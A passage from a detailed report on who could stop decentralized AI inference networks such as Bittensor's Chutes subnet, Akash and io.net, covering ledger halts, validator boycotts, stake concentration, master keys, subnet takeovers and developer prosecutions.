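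Transactions were disabled for much longer than that. The Block reported that by the morning of 4 July, the last transaction was about 35 hours old. A day after explaining the cause, the foundation said in a further statement, relayed by Coinlive, that it was still working to restore the ledger. It wanted to finish reviewing its code and then reopen in stages.

In an undated notice, Opentensor said that the ledger would open to every type of transaction in less than an hour, and that version 7.3.0 of the Bittensor software would come out the same day. That version dates from about 12 July, so the restrictions probably lasted around ten days.

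It is unclear whether subnets kept answering requests during the stop. The firewall didn't cover the miners' machines, but many subnets' programs regularly read the list of miners from the ledger. A program that couldn't connect may have failed unless its developers had planned for that. Chutes opened after the July 2024 stop, so the stop didn't test its gateway.

### What users and nodes would notice

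If Bittensor's ledger stopped today, Chutes' customers could keep using the service. They could spend their existing balances and add money by card, but not in TAO. The people who supply the service would bear the losses. New miners couldn't register, scoring validators couldn't submit scores, and nobody could sell or transfer tokens.

Miners' earnings would depend on how the ledger stopped. If blocks continued, as they did in the July 2024 stop, miners would probably keep earning tokens according to the last scores submitted, but they couldn't sell them. If blocks stopped too, as they did in May 2025, there would be no new tokens. At November 2026 prices, a week without blocks would cost Chutes' miners about $224,000.

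On Akash, customers' deposits shrink only when the ledger adds new blocks, so even an almost empty deposit doesn't run out while the ledger is stopped. During that time the provider runs the customer's model without earning anything, unless they shut it down by hand.

Stopping the ledger would help an authority most right after it had taken many nodes offline. Akash customers whose provider had lost its machines couldn't rent replacements until the ledger restarted. The combination would be less effective against Chutes, because miners who have already registered can add servers without making a transaction.

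Bittensor's authorities could also block particular transactions without stopping the chain, because they choose which transactions go into each block. An organization that ran all of them could exclude every new registration on subnet 64 while the rest of the network kept running. This would be much harder with 20 independent authorities. Even if 19 refused a transaction, the twentieth would include it within four minutes, unless the others also rejected its blocks. Some Ethereum validators were similarly reluctant to include Tornado Cash transactions, which delayed those transactions by only seconds.

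### How long nodes would work unpaid

No known stop has lasted long enough to show when operators give up. Solana was unusable for five hours in February 2024, according to Blockworks' *Solana outage caused by a previously identified bug, devs say*, but io.net had not yet launched its token. Bittensor's stop in July 2024 was long enough to matter, but miners probably still earned tokens while it lasted. Akash's ledger normally stops on purpose for major upgrades and resumes once validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power have restarted with the new software. Providers are therefore used to short stops, but we can infer little from these about how they would respond to a long one.

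Chutes' pay rule gives miners a reason to work through a short stop. Each daily payment covers the previous seven days of work, so one day's work counts toward seven payments. If no blocks appear for three days, the first day's work still earns four of its seven payments, the second day's earns five, and the third day's earns six. Miners would receive 15 of 21 payments, or about 2.1 days' pay for three days' work.

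In a ten-day stop, miners earn nothing for work on the first four days and a total of three days' pay for the remaining six. If a GPU costs $45 a day to run and normally earns the same, a miner with ten of them would spend $4,500 during the stop and later recover about $1,350. This assumes that Chutes keeps recording the work and that validators submit new scores as soon as the ledger restarts.

Miners wouldn't know how long a stop would last. Earlier stops ended within hours or days, so most miners would probably stay for the first few days. Those who rent GPUs by the hour would probably start leaving in the second week, and those with long contracts later. These timings are guesses based on miners' costs, and news that the ledger was about to restart, or never would, could quickly change them.

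Chutes could also pay miners in dollars from its revenue while the ledger was down. Even if the ledger never came back, that revenue would pay for up to about 40% of the GPUs that token payments could cover in November, as long as customers stayed and paid by card.

io.net would have an easier time, because it keeps track of its workers itself and could settle what it owed once Solana restarted. A short outage would then only delay the owners' pay.

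### Hetzner and the Solana validators

Validators often run in other companies' data centers, so one hosting company can remove many otherwise unrelated validators at once. In November 2022, the German company Hetzner cut off Solana validators on its servers because its terms of service didn't allow this use. More than 1,000 validators, with a little over 20% of the stake, went offline. This was less than a third of the stake, so Solana kept adding and finalizing blocks. The operators gradually moved to other hosts.

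A loss of that size would have done more harm if Solana had already been down. To restart after a complete stop, validators agree on the last good block, install any software fix and wait until 80% of the stake is back online. A host whose machines ran slightly more than 20% of the stake could hold up the restart until its customers moved elsewhere or the other validators agreed to go on without them.

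Outside such accidents, nobody can stop Solana with a single instruction. In late November 2026, Anza, which maintains one of the main validator programs, told operators to install an urgent update. Each operator still had to install it themselves, and there was no reliable count of how many had (Rivas, 2026, *Solana News*).

### Open entry and elected validators

Anyone can add nodes to Bittensor, but this doesn't weaken the authorities' control of its ledger. A person who connects 1,000 GPUs to Chutes becomes a large miner but gets no say in which blocks go onto the ledger. According to Bittensor, people can also run their own copy of the ledger, check its blocks and relay transactions, but neither this nor owning TAO makes them an authority. If the authorities disappeared, people with copies could restart the ledger under new authorities, but they would have to persuade exchanges, miners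 and token holders to treat the restarted version as the real Bittensor.

Bittensor plans to replace proof of authority with nominated proof of stake. Under this system, organizations volunteer as chain validators, TAO holders put their stake behind the ones they trust, and the ledger picks the active validators based on that stake. If Bittensor followed Polkadot, a blockchain that already uses this system, each elected validator would have an equal vote. Stopping finality would then take 7 of 20 validators, or 34 of 100, possibly in many countries.

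Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor who goes by Const, wants the change partly for this reason. According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*, he argues that Bittensor can't be called unstoppable while a small group controls the ledger, and that this control becomes a weakness as governments start to notice the network. He was also stepping down as the foundation's chief executive.

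The change would take away Bittensor's means of halting the chain quickly in an emergency. In 2024 the foundation blocked every transaction within 15 minutes, and independent validators would have found it hard to agree that fast. Shin's subtitle for the account of the 2025 freeze, "Centralization Saves the Day?", raises the same trade-off.

Elections also don't guarantee that validators are independent. One large holder could back several validators of its own, and customers who stake through an exchange may leave the choice to the exchange. If 7 of 20 validators rented servers from the same company, that company could stop finality by itself.

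#### Where the change stands

As of December 2026, Bittensor still appears to use proof of authority. At the start of the year, TAO Daily reported that the foundation intended to spread the chain validators among several organizations within six months. By August, Bittensor was describing the switch to nominated proof of stake as roughly a year away, with no fixed date. Its November 2026 release list didn't include the switch among either finished or upcoming upgrades.

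The first of two obstacles in Bittensor's February 2026 roadmap is paying elected validators. Bittensor wants to use transaction fees, which may at first be only enough for them to break even.

The other obstacle is a feature that encrypts transactions until they are in a block, so nobody can profit from seeing a trade before it happens. It currently depends on a single key held by the validator that writes the block, which is acceptable only while everyone trusts the authorities. A version that didn't require that trust would also make it harder for validators to leave out particular transactions, since they couldn't read them first.

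TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May 2026 that the foundation planned to dissolve and that its teams were moving to other companies. An authority that wanted to stop the ledger would first have to find out who now runs the approved machines. Those operators can still block every transaction, as the foundation did in 2024.

After the switch, a software fault could still stop all the validators at once. Kusama, a test network for Polkadot, already elects its validators. According to *[2025-08-24] Kusama stall postmortem* (2025), a bug stopped them all from producing blocks for about nine minutes in August 2025.

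## Scoring validators, large stakeholders and subnet owners

Bittensor's scoring validators, who grade the miners' work, can cut off one miner's pay while the ledger runs normally and everyone else earns as usual. Akash, io.net and Petals have no scoring validators, so they lack this point of leverage.

### How a majority sets a miner's pay to zero

Yuma Consensus is the formula that turns weights, the grades validators give miners, into pay. It caps, or "clips", each miner's weights at the highest level supported by validators who together hold at least half of the active stake. Validators' own pay depends on their "bonds" with miners. A validator's bond with a miner is its share of the stake-weighted grades that the miner received. For each miner, the validator earns its bond multiplied by the miner's earnings.

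Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 25% and 35% of the stake. C thinks miner X did 60% of the useful work and miner Y did 40%. A and B have agreed to boycott X, so they give all their weight to Y.

| | Stake | Weight for X | Weight for Y | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40% | 0 | 1 | 50.6% |
| Validator B | 25% | 0 | 1 | 31.6% |
| Validator C | 35% | 0.6, clipped to 0 | 0.4 | 17.7% |
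| Miner's share of miners' pay | | 0% | 100% | |

Only C, which holds 35% of the stake, gave X a weight above zero, so the ledger cuts C's weight for X from 0.6 to zero. Y's total is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.79, and X's is zero, so Y gets everything. Without clipping, X would have received 21%.

C also loses about half of its income, because it gave most of its weight to a miner who earned nothing. If C copied A and B, it would earn 35% again. X's pay stops at the next payment round. C's loss builds more slowly, because a typical subnet bases only 10% of each bond on the latest grades. About half of the loss occurs within seven rounds, or a little over eight hours.

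A minority can do much less. If A and B gave X its fair 60% and only C boycotted it, X's share would fall to 49%. Bittensor designed the formula to stop small groups from overpaying miners they favor. Its guarantees depend on an honest majority, because the formula treats the majority's scores as the consensus even when the majority wants to punish a miner.

The majority also has to keep grading. The formula ignores inactive stake, so if A and B went offline, C would soon decide the grades alone and X would get 60%. Sanctions usually make companies withdraw, but an authority that drove large validators off Bittensor would leave the grading to those that stayed. It would instead need a court to order the large validators to stay and give zeros, which is a more unusual request.

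A majority can cut off every miner on a subnet by giving its weight to an account that destroys the tokens it receives. SuperBurn, a contract for this purpose, is public on GitHub, with a warning that only coordination among validators keeps the weight there. Gaspar found that about half of Bittensor's subnets were already destroying nearly all of their miners' tokens in April 2026.

### How few wallets hold the stake

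A boycott is practical only if a small number of validators hold most of the stake. The largest study of this, *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), uses 6.66 million daily wallet records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. On the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and they held less than half on only three subnets.

These percentages make the concentration look somewhat worse than it was. Some subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in the data, although a subnet normally has room for 256 accounts at a time. Most of those wallets must have belonged to miners who had since left, and miners typically stake little. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%.

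Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the wallets' shares. Its median was 0.089, the value for a subnet where about 11 wallets hold equal stakes. In such a subnet, six wallets would be enough for a boycott.

The number of wallets doesn't show how many people are involved. One person can own 20 wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it looks. An exchange can also hold the stake of thousands of customers in one wallet. The customers own the tokens, but the exchange decides the grades, so for this lever it counts as one decision-maker.

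Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, which has an interest in finding faults with Bittensor, but they used public ledger data that others can check. They proposed capping how much of any one wallet's stake counts. A majority would then require more wallets, which would also make an emergency boycott harder to organize.

#### After the February 2025 redesign

The data end the day before Bittensor gave each subnet its own token. Until then, the 64 largest validators also decided how to divide new TAO among subnets, so they could have cut off a whole subnet's funding directly. Market prices now determine that division.

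Comparable studies of the new system are scarce. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) covers 128 subnets after the change, but it measures stake by the number of tokens staked, which doesn't show how few wallets hold them.

Root is a pool for people who want to stake TAO without choosing a subnet. It held 5.44 million TAO in July 2026, 73% of all staked TAO, according to Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026). Taostats' *Subnet Metagraph* lists the 25 largest of root's 64 validators in September. The top four held 3.11 million TAO, or about 57% of root's July total. The top five held 3.35 million, a majority of root's September total even if each of the 39 unlisted validators held as much as the smallest listed one, 30,000 TAO.

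Bittensor described root stake as "won by incumbency", because stakers tend to choose validators that are already large. Since July, a new validator has been able to buy a seat for as little as 1 TAO instead of needing a large stake first, but it still has to attract stakers to gain any weight.

### The companies that grade the miners

Many of the largest validators are businesses with names and offices. FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* ranks 25 commercial validators, most of which work on nearly all of Bittensor's 128 subnets. Yuma, a subsidiary of the American crypto company Digital Currency Group, covers 127 subnets, and the exchange Kraken covers 123. FlowSniper stakes with one of the validators it ranks, but its counts come from Taostats' public data. According to FlowSniper, the 25 hold the overwhelming majority of root stake.

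TAO Daily's *Yuma Hits 800k $TAO Staked, Eyes the 1 Million Mark* puts Yuma's stake at more than 800,000 TAO. If all of that was on root, it was about 15% of the July total. By September, Yuma had more than $200 million staked, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*.

Other regulated firms bring in more stake. BitGo, which holds crypto for institutions, added staking of subnet tokens in spring 2026, as Zacharia reports in *From Yuma, with love (and Oro)*. TAO Daily reports that the Swedish company Safello listed a TAO-staking fund on Euronext Paris in June. A fund or custodian can choose which validator gets its stake, even if it doesn't grade miners itself, and a regulator can ask it to choose another.

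A court can serve Yuma or Kraken with an order, and both would lose a great deal by ignoring it. An anonymous miner with rented GPUs is much harder to reach. But three of the 25 validators appear in FlowSniper's table only as account addresses, and others use brand names that don't identify an owner.

Some validators might join a boycott without being ordered to. TAO Daily notes that many copy the grades given by the leading validator on a subnet, while Yuma calculates its own. If the leader gave a miner zero, the copiers would do the same.

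However, stakers can move their tokens to another validator. FlowSniper Research found that on the median subnet the best validator earned its stakers 12% more than the median one, and it advises stakers to choose validators by their returns. A boycotting minority that lost half its income, like C in the example, would compare very badly. A boycotting majority loses no grading income, so its stakers would object only on principle or because the subnet's token was falling.

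#### Why a subnet's age matters

Root stake counts on every subnet, but only at 18% of its value. According to Taostats, a validator with 1 million TAO on root has the same weight on a subnet as one with 180,000 of that subnet's tokens. New subnets have issued few tokens, so root validators dominate them. As a subnet issues more tokens, people who stake them gain influence.

The table assumes that all root stake takes part in the grading, that a subnet pays out 7,200 tokens a day, and that holders stake every token. It combines July's root total with September's figures for the five largest validators.

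| Subnet | Its own tokens staked | All root validators' share | Five largest root validators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month old | 216,000 | 82% | 51% |
| About 4½ months old | 979,000 | 50% | 31% |
| Chutes, roughly | 3.3 million | 23% | 14% |

The Chutes figure is a rough estimate made by subtracting the 3.2 million tokens in its trading pool from the 6.5 million issued. If the 6.5 million didn't include the pool, root validators would have even less influence.

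The large companies couldn't boycott Chutes' miners with root stake alone. They would also need a large amount of staked Chutes tokens. Customers may have already staked some with them, but Chutes also runs its own validator, which works only on subnet 64. Most other validators on the subnet can base their grades on the records of Chutes' central validator, so the most direct way to get a miner's grades cut to zero is to approach Chutes.

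Bittensor has built a feature that would give root validators another form of financial leverage over subnets, but it was disabled at launch. Subnets pay root stakers about 983 TAO a day, worth about $185,000 at July's price of about $189 per TAO. Once Bittensor enables the feature, each root validator will choose which subnets' tokens to buy with its stakers' share. Large validators could then refuse to buy the tokens of inference subnets.

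### What a subnet owner controls

The subnet owner writes the grading rules. As Lui and Sun explain, these specify what miners must do, how validators should test them and how to turn the results into scores. An owner could publish new scoring code that gives zero to any miner serving a particular dangerous model. Validators that installed the code would all apply the same policy, but each could refuse the update.

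Since spring 2026, owners have also had a more direct way to stop payments. In May, TAO Daily reported that owners would soon be able to turn off emission in their own subnets, and a list of software changes on NewReleases includes a switch for this. Owners can use it without a majority of the stake. Persuading one owner is much easier for an authority than persuading several validators, and Chutes' owner is a known company.

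#### How token holders can replace an owner

Until July 2026, nobody could take an owner's position by buying or staking tokens, and an owner could lose a subnet only if the ledger removed it for earning too little. In February 2026, the ledger removed Polaris, a GPU marketplace on subnet 49, after its four months of protection ran out. Another team, Nepher AI, then took the slot, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Subnet 49 Takeover*.

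The developer Covenant AI showed the weakness of this arrangement in April 2026, when it left Bittensor after a dispute over suspended emission. It owned three subnets, and TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* reports that it kept collecting the owner's 18% after it left. Miners began restoring the subnets from the public code, according to COINTURK NEWS. A subnet can therefore survive its owner's departure, at least if outsiders have the code. Chutes would be harder to restore because some of its security checks and all of its signing keys are private.

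Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes the rule that Bittensor introduced in response. People can lock a subnet's tokens behind a chosen account and build up "conviction", a score that grows with time. An account with enough conviction can take over the subnet. The first version added up everyone's conviction and required a total of 10% of the subnet's tokens. According to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026), a stricter rule replaced it on 14 August 2026:

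- The subnet must be at least a year old.
- One account must have conviction worth more than 18% of the eligible tokens, which exclude tokens that the protocol owns or has destroyed.
- That account must have more conviction than any other, including the owner's.

A challenger's conviction after t days is L × (1 − e^(−t/43)), where L is the number of tokens locked. It reaches 63% of L after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. The owner's conviction counts in full immediately.

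On the same rough figures as before, someone trying to take over Chutes by buying tokens from its pool and locking enough to make up 30% of the eligible supply would need about 1.4 million tokens. Buying that many at once would push up the price, so they would pay about $27 million. They would then have to wait about six weeks to pass 18%. The owner could see this happening and lock more tokens at any time to stay ahead.

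Other subnets are cheaper to take over. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimated the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough. The median was 3,915 TAO, or about $716,000 at late November's price. Five cost less than 1,000 TAO. On 21, the pool couldn't supply enough tokens in a single purchase. The owner had the most conviction on all 88.

A takeover would not help an authority that needed a halt this week. The new owner of subnet 64 would receive 18% of the subnet's emission and control its settings on the ledger, but Chutes would still have the gateway, the keys and the customers. On a community call that TAO Daily covered, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves said validators could also refuse to shift their weights for a hostile new owner.

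The rule matters more for how long an owner's cooperation would last. If Chutes' owner turned off the miners' pay at an authority's request, token holders could try to replace the owner, but they would need weeks and a lot of money. The owner could delay them further by locking enough of its own tokens.

### Where a miner goes after a zero

A miner graded zero still has the GPU and the model. On Chutes, the miner would also keep receiving prompts, because the gateway doesn't need the ledger's grades.

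Without pay, though, most miners would probably look for other work within days. Joining another subnet costs a registration fee in TAO and perhaps a deposit, and the miner may need to install different software. Miners could move, for example, to Targon, which sells protected computing to businesses, or Lium, which rents out GPUs. TAO Times' *Jason Calacanis Backed Bittensor Fund* names both alongside Chutes as the main computing subnets in 2025, when the three received nearly 20% of the network's emission.

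The list of inference subnets also keeps changing. In May 2026 a subnet called Good Morning launched to sell inference through OpenRouter, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week*. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* describes how subnet 14, formerly Taohash, was preparing the same month to reopen as Cacheon, an inference competition.

#### Whether a boycott could cover every inference subnet

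The large root validators could score miners zero on many subnets on the same day. They already grade miners on nearly all subnets, and because their root stake counts on every subnet at once, they would need no extra stake to add another to the boycott. Nobody appears to have tried this, so it is unknown how many would cooperate.

The big companies would have the most power over new subnets, where the five largest might hold a majority. On older ones such as Chutes, they would need the owner or large holders of the subnet's token to join in. A boycott by the big companies alone would therefore work better at keeping miners out of new subnets than at stopping the established services they came from. An authority could stop those services by ordering the owners of the older subnets to turn off emission, if it could reach all of them.

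GPU rental makes it much harder for validators to stop all inference. On a subnet like Lium, a customer can rent a machine and run any open-weight model on it, so validators who wanted to stop inference there would have to cut off harmless customers too. Even if they gave miners zero scores on all 128 subnets, the miners could move the same GPUs to Akash, io.net or an ordinary rental market such as vast.ai, where Bittensor's validators have no influence.

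## Core developers and the keys that change the software

Core developers can change the subnet rules that scoring validators apply. A change requires someone to authorize it on the ledger, someone to publish the programs that miners, validators and customers install, and enough people to accept it. A handful of people can authorize and publish a change, but they can't force anyone to accept it, because anyone with a copy of the software can keep running it without them.

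### The master key to Bittensor's ledger

Bittensor's ledger has a master key, called sudo, that can change any of its rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the key belongs to the Triumvirate, a group of three Opentensor Foundation keyholders. Any two of them can use it, according to Bittensor's developer documentation. An authority seeking an emergency rule change would therefore need two keyholders to sign, and blocking a change would also take two keyholders refusing to sign.

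The rules are a program stored on the ledger. When the Triumvirate approves a new version, every computer that keeps a copy of the ledger switches to it at the same block, and the owners don't have to install anything. Before the Triumvirate approves an ordinary upgrade, the project's automated release system must approve it, as Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)* explains. Each keyholder can rebuild the new program from the public code to check that it matches. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lists 11 upgrades in July and August 2026, so the keyholders are used to signing more than once a week.

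The Triumvirate can also use the master key to change individual settings without a full upgrade. Bittensor's *Subtensor Pallets and Extrinsics* and Taostats' *List of the Most Common Extrinsics* give the commands. The table shows how the most useful changes would affect Chutes.

| Action with the master key | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Close registration on subnet 64 | New miners can't join | Registered miners keep working and can add servers |
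| Turn off the subnet's new TAO | The trading pool stops growing | Miners still receive Chutes tokens |
| Turn off the subnet's token | Miners can't swap their pay for TAO | Customers can still pay by card |
| Block all transfers, as in July 2024 | Nobody can move or sell tokens | Customers can spend their existing balances |
| Install new rules | Any payment or registration on the ledger | The gateway still forwards prompts to the nodes |

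None of these actions can stop a running GPU. Even if the Triumvirate removed subnet 64 from the ledger, Chutes could keep sending prompts to its miners as long as it found another way to pay them.

Turning off a subnet's TAO does not stop its owner, validators and miners from receiving the subnet's tokens. According to Bittensor's *set-subnet-emission-enabled*, the command affects only what the ledger adds to the subnet's trading pool. Chutes reportedly went without new TAO for a time in spring 2026 and still paid its miners. If a subnet fakes its work, the Triumvirate or a validator can take the harsher step of having the miners' tokens destroyed, according to TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*.

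Subnet owners were also supposed to control the switch that turns a subnet's emissions on or off, and an early version of the code let them use it. On 25 May, *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin* (2026) proposed reserving the switch for the Triumvirate. The proposal came from the account unconst, which appears to belong to Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. By the end of November, Bittensor's instructions required the master key to use the switch.

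An authority that wants a subnet's emission switched off has to approach the Triumvirate. Since October, subnet owners have been able to change how their subnet divides its tokens, but they can't lower the miners' share below 33%. On Chutes, where miners usually get 41%, a reduction to that minimum would cut their pay by about a fifth. To stop a miner's pay completely, the owner would have to use the scoring rules.

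### The vote that is supposed to replace the key

Bittensor plans to replace the master key with a vote in two stages. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. The change goes forward if two of the three members approve it.
3. Up to 32 reviewers get at least 24 hours to vote. They are the 16 subnet owners with the highest-priced subnets and the 16 root validators with the most stake.
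4. The change takes effect automatically unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it.

Votes against a change can extend the review to two days, while 75% in favor ends it immediately. With 32 reviewers, it takes 17 votes against a change to cancel it. If 16 voted against it and the other 16 didn't vote, the change would still take effect.

This system would make an emergency measure slower but not much harder to pass. An authority would need one proposer and two members of the Triumvirate, and enough reviewers could still block the measure. If 24 reviewers supported it, it could take effect within minutes of the Triumvirate's approval. Otherwise it would take a day or two. Opponents couldn't quickly buy seats to block it, because a large stakeholder needs about 30 days of recorded stake to qualify, seats change only every 60 days, and the list of voters is fixed once a review begins.

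The vote also wouldn't remove the Triumvirate's influence over who takes part. The current holders of the master key appoint the proposers and the Triumvirate's members, so they could fill both groups before giving up their direct power.

The evidence suggests that the Triumvirate still held the master key in December 2026. Bittensor's draft documentation, *Governance* (2026), described the new system as live from 24 June, but Bittensor last edited the draft on 19 June, so it was describing a plan. Taostats' *Governance* (2026) noted on 11 June that the code was unfinished and had not reached the test network for developers.

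Bittensor described the new system as undeployed on 3 August, and the Rao Foundation was still asking the Triumvirate to sign upgrades that month. Neither the list of releases through October nor the list of upcoming upgrades includes the new system. Gaspar reports that Bittensor had hoped to have fully decentralized governance by the end of 2026.

An authority may find it harder to identify the keyholders. Bittensor's documentation links all three keys to the Opentensor Foundation, which announced in May that it was winding down. The keys will still work after the foundation closes, but there may no longer be an office that can receive a court order.

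### Rule changes on Akash and io.net

Akash has no equivalent of the Triumvirate. Holders of staked AKT vote on changes to the ledger, and each validator votes on behalf of its stakers who don't vote. To change the software, an authority would have to win a public vote lasting days and then rely on dozens of validators to install the upgrade.

Akash's move to Solana could concentrate this power. Solana lets the creator of a program keep a key that can replace the program's code. If Akash's developers kept such a key for the marketplace, a few people could close the marketplace to new leases, much as the Triumvirate can close registration on a subnet. Token holders could avoid this by putting the key under the control of a vote. They could also give up the key, but then nobody could repair the program.

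At io.net, the company writes the rules and the software, and its managers can change either without asking token holders. They can refuse a type of machine, stop offering a model or close a customer's account. An authority that wanted any of these steps taken would need only the company's cooperation or a court order against it.

### Who publishes the software

A signed rule change affects only the ledger. The programs on people's computers come from whoever controls the official code and the packages built from it. On Bittensor, miners and validators use a command-line tool, btcli, to register, stake and move tokens, and a Python toolkit to write programs that work with the ledger.

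Control of these tools changed hands twice in 2026. BlockEden's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* reports that on 2 April the Opentensor Foundation transferred nine core code repositories, including both tools, to an organization it calls Latent 11. BlockEden, which sells access to blockchains, warned that one organization now maintained the only widely used version. By contrast, at least five independent teams write competing programs for Ethereum. BlockEden isn't entirely reliable on Bittensor, since it also wrote that governance had already moved onto the ledger.

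By July, the official tools had moved again. Arbos describes a release that put the ledger's software, both tools and the documentation in a single repository belonging to the Rao Foundation. Users had to uninstall the old command-line package before installing its replacement. After that, Latent was probably the wrong organization to approach about Bittensor's official releases.

In late May 2024, someone placed a fake version of Bittensor's toolkit in the public library from which users normally install it, and it stayed there for about a week. Some users installed it and then used their keys, which made the thefts of July 2024 possible. They evidently trusted the official source and didn't inspect the code. A legitimate publisher who released an update at an authority's request could expect similar trust, at least until users learned what the update did.

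But the fake package affected only people who installed it that week. Many professional operators test updates first or stay on an old version for months, and a miner who disliked a change could edit the public code to remove it. Publishing an update is therefore a slow way to affect a whole network.

An update is more effective when combined with a signed rule change. Some commands in Bittensor's old tools stopped working after the July upgrade because the ledger no longer accepted them, so people who used those commands had to update. Chutes has even more control over its miners' software because its gateway checks each protected machine before giving it work. A miner who refuses a required update can keep the old version but may receive no prompts.

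### The Covenant AI dispute

The most serious public accusation about the use of these powers came from Covenant AI, which ran three of Bittensor's best-known subnets. Templar (subnet 3) trained models, Basilica supplied computing power, and Grail refined finished models. In March 2026, more than 70 contributors to Templar completed Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model.

On 9 April, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his claim that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate in practice and made changes whenever he wanted. Dare accused Steeves of suspending emission to Covenant's subnets, stopping the team from moderating its own discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens to pressure the company.

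Steeves replied the next day that he had no ability to suspend emission. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' pay. Because new TAO still followed investors' money at the time, his sales would have reduced Covenant's emission without a privileged command. He also said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism in one channel.

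#### What the public record supports

The public record fits Steeves's explanation of the emission better than Dare's. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* confirms that between training runs, Templar's own leaders had chosen to destroy almost all of the tokens allotted to miners. They saw no reason to pay miners when there was no model to train, and gave the remaining 5% or so to the winner of an engineering contest.

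A privileged command would have left a permanent record on the ledger. Neither The Block nor TAO Daily reports that Dare pointed to one. The current emission switch probably didn't exist yet, since TAO Daily still listed it as an upcoming feature in May.

The size of the sales is less clear. Steeves put them at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* quotes a supporter of his, the owner of the Lium subnet, who put them at roughly 5% of Steeves's tokens. Both can be true, because the first figure is a share of his total investment in the teams and the second is a share of the tokens he held.

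Dare sold tokens too. TAO Daily found two transfers from his wallets within hours of the announcement, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, together worth about $10 million. Many people therefore suspected that the complaint about governance was an excuse to cash out. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that several owners of other subnets defended Steeves. Their businesses depended on a network in which he had great influence, so they had a reason to take his side, though the article argues that they also had every commercial reason to stay neutral.

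Steeves denied that he personally could suspend emission, but according to The Block he didn't respond to Dare's broader accusation that he effectively controlled the Triumvirate. If two keyholders routinely did what he asked, he would have the power to suspend emission without holding a key. An authority would then need to persuade only him, and requiring two signatures would offer little protection against misuse.

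#### What happened to the subnets

Covenant's departure did not end work on its subnets. TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?* describes Steeves's plan to give the ownership keys to developers who had worked for Covenant and already knew the code. Gaspar reports that people on subnet 3 had begun training a new model by mid-May, but it had 1 billion parameters, about one-seventieth as many as Covenant-72B. It is unclear who holds the three ownership keys now.

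The dispute also led to the rule that lets token holders replace a subnet's owner. The rule depended on the Triumvirate at first, since takeovers would become possible only after a further transaction with the master key, according to TAO Daily.

Steeves's sales show that a large investor can reduce a subnet's emission without special permission. This still works under the formula that Bittensor adopted in July, which is based on each subnet's average token price and penalizes subnets that destroy their miners' pay. But a sale takes time to lower the average, and other investors can buy the tokens.

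### Prosecuting developers

An authority can also threaten developers with prison. The clearest precedent is the prosecution of the developers of Tornado Cash, a payment-hiding service that the US government sanctioned in 2022. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023, according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). In a separate case, a Dutch court sentenced a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison in May 2024, and he appealed.

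On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors want to try Storm again on those charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal.

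A prosecution is far too slow to halt a service in an emergency. The Tornado Cash retrial will start more than three years after the charges, and the service has worked throughout. Its developers couldn't have turned off its unchangeable contracts even to avoid prison. Bittensor's keyholders and Chutes' managers have systems they can turn off, and the threat of charges could persuade them to do so within hours.

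Prosecutors would need a different law, however, such as one on sanctions or on knowingly helping a criminal. Storm's conviction concerns moving other people's money without a license, and running an AI model isn't money transmission. An emergency court order would probably be simpler, since a court could tell a keyholder what to do without anyone first having to prove a crime.

Prosecutions may also weaken this lever over time. A developer who expects to be held responsible for a network has a reason to give up its keys, and then nobody can use them in an emergency. Giving up the keys may not protect the developer, however, since the jury convicted Storm even though he couldn't change the contracts.

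### Leaving with a copy

The main limit on developers' power is that participants can fork the network, which means copying the software, and usually the ledger, and continuing under different control. Miners and validators who hated a rule imposed by the Triumvirate could start a second Bittensor ledger without the Triumvirate's key. The best-known revolt of this kind took place in 2020 on Steem, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for blog posts.

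#### From Steem to Hive

In February 2020, the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. Steem's token holders elected its 20 main block producers, called witnesses, and the purchase included roughly a fifth of all Steem tokens, enough to dominate those elections. The witnesses feared a takeover and installed software that froze the company's tokens.

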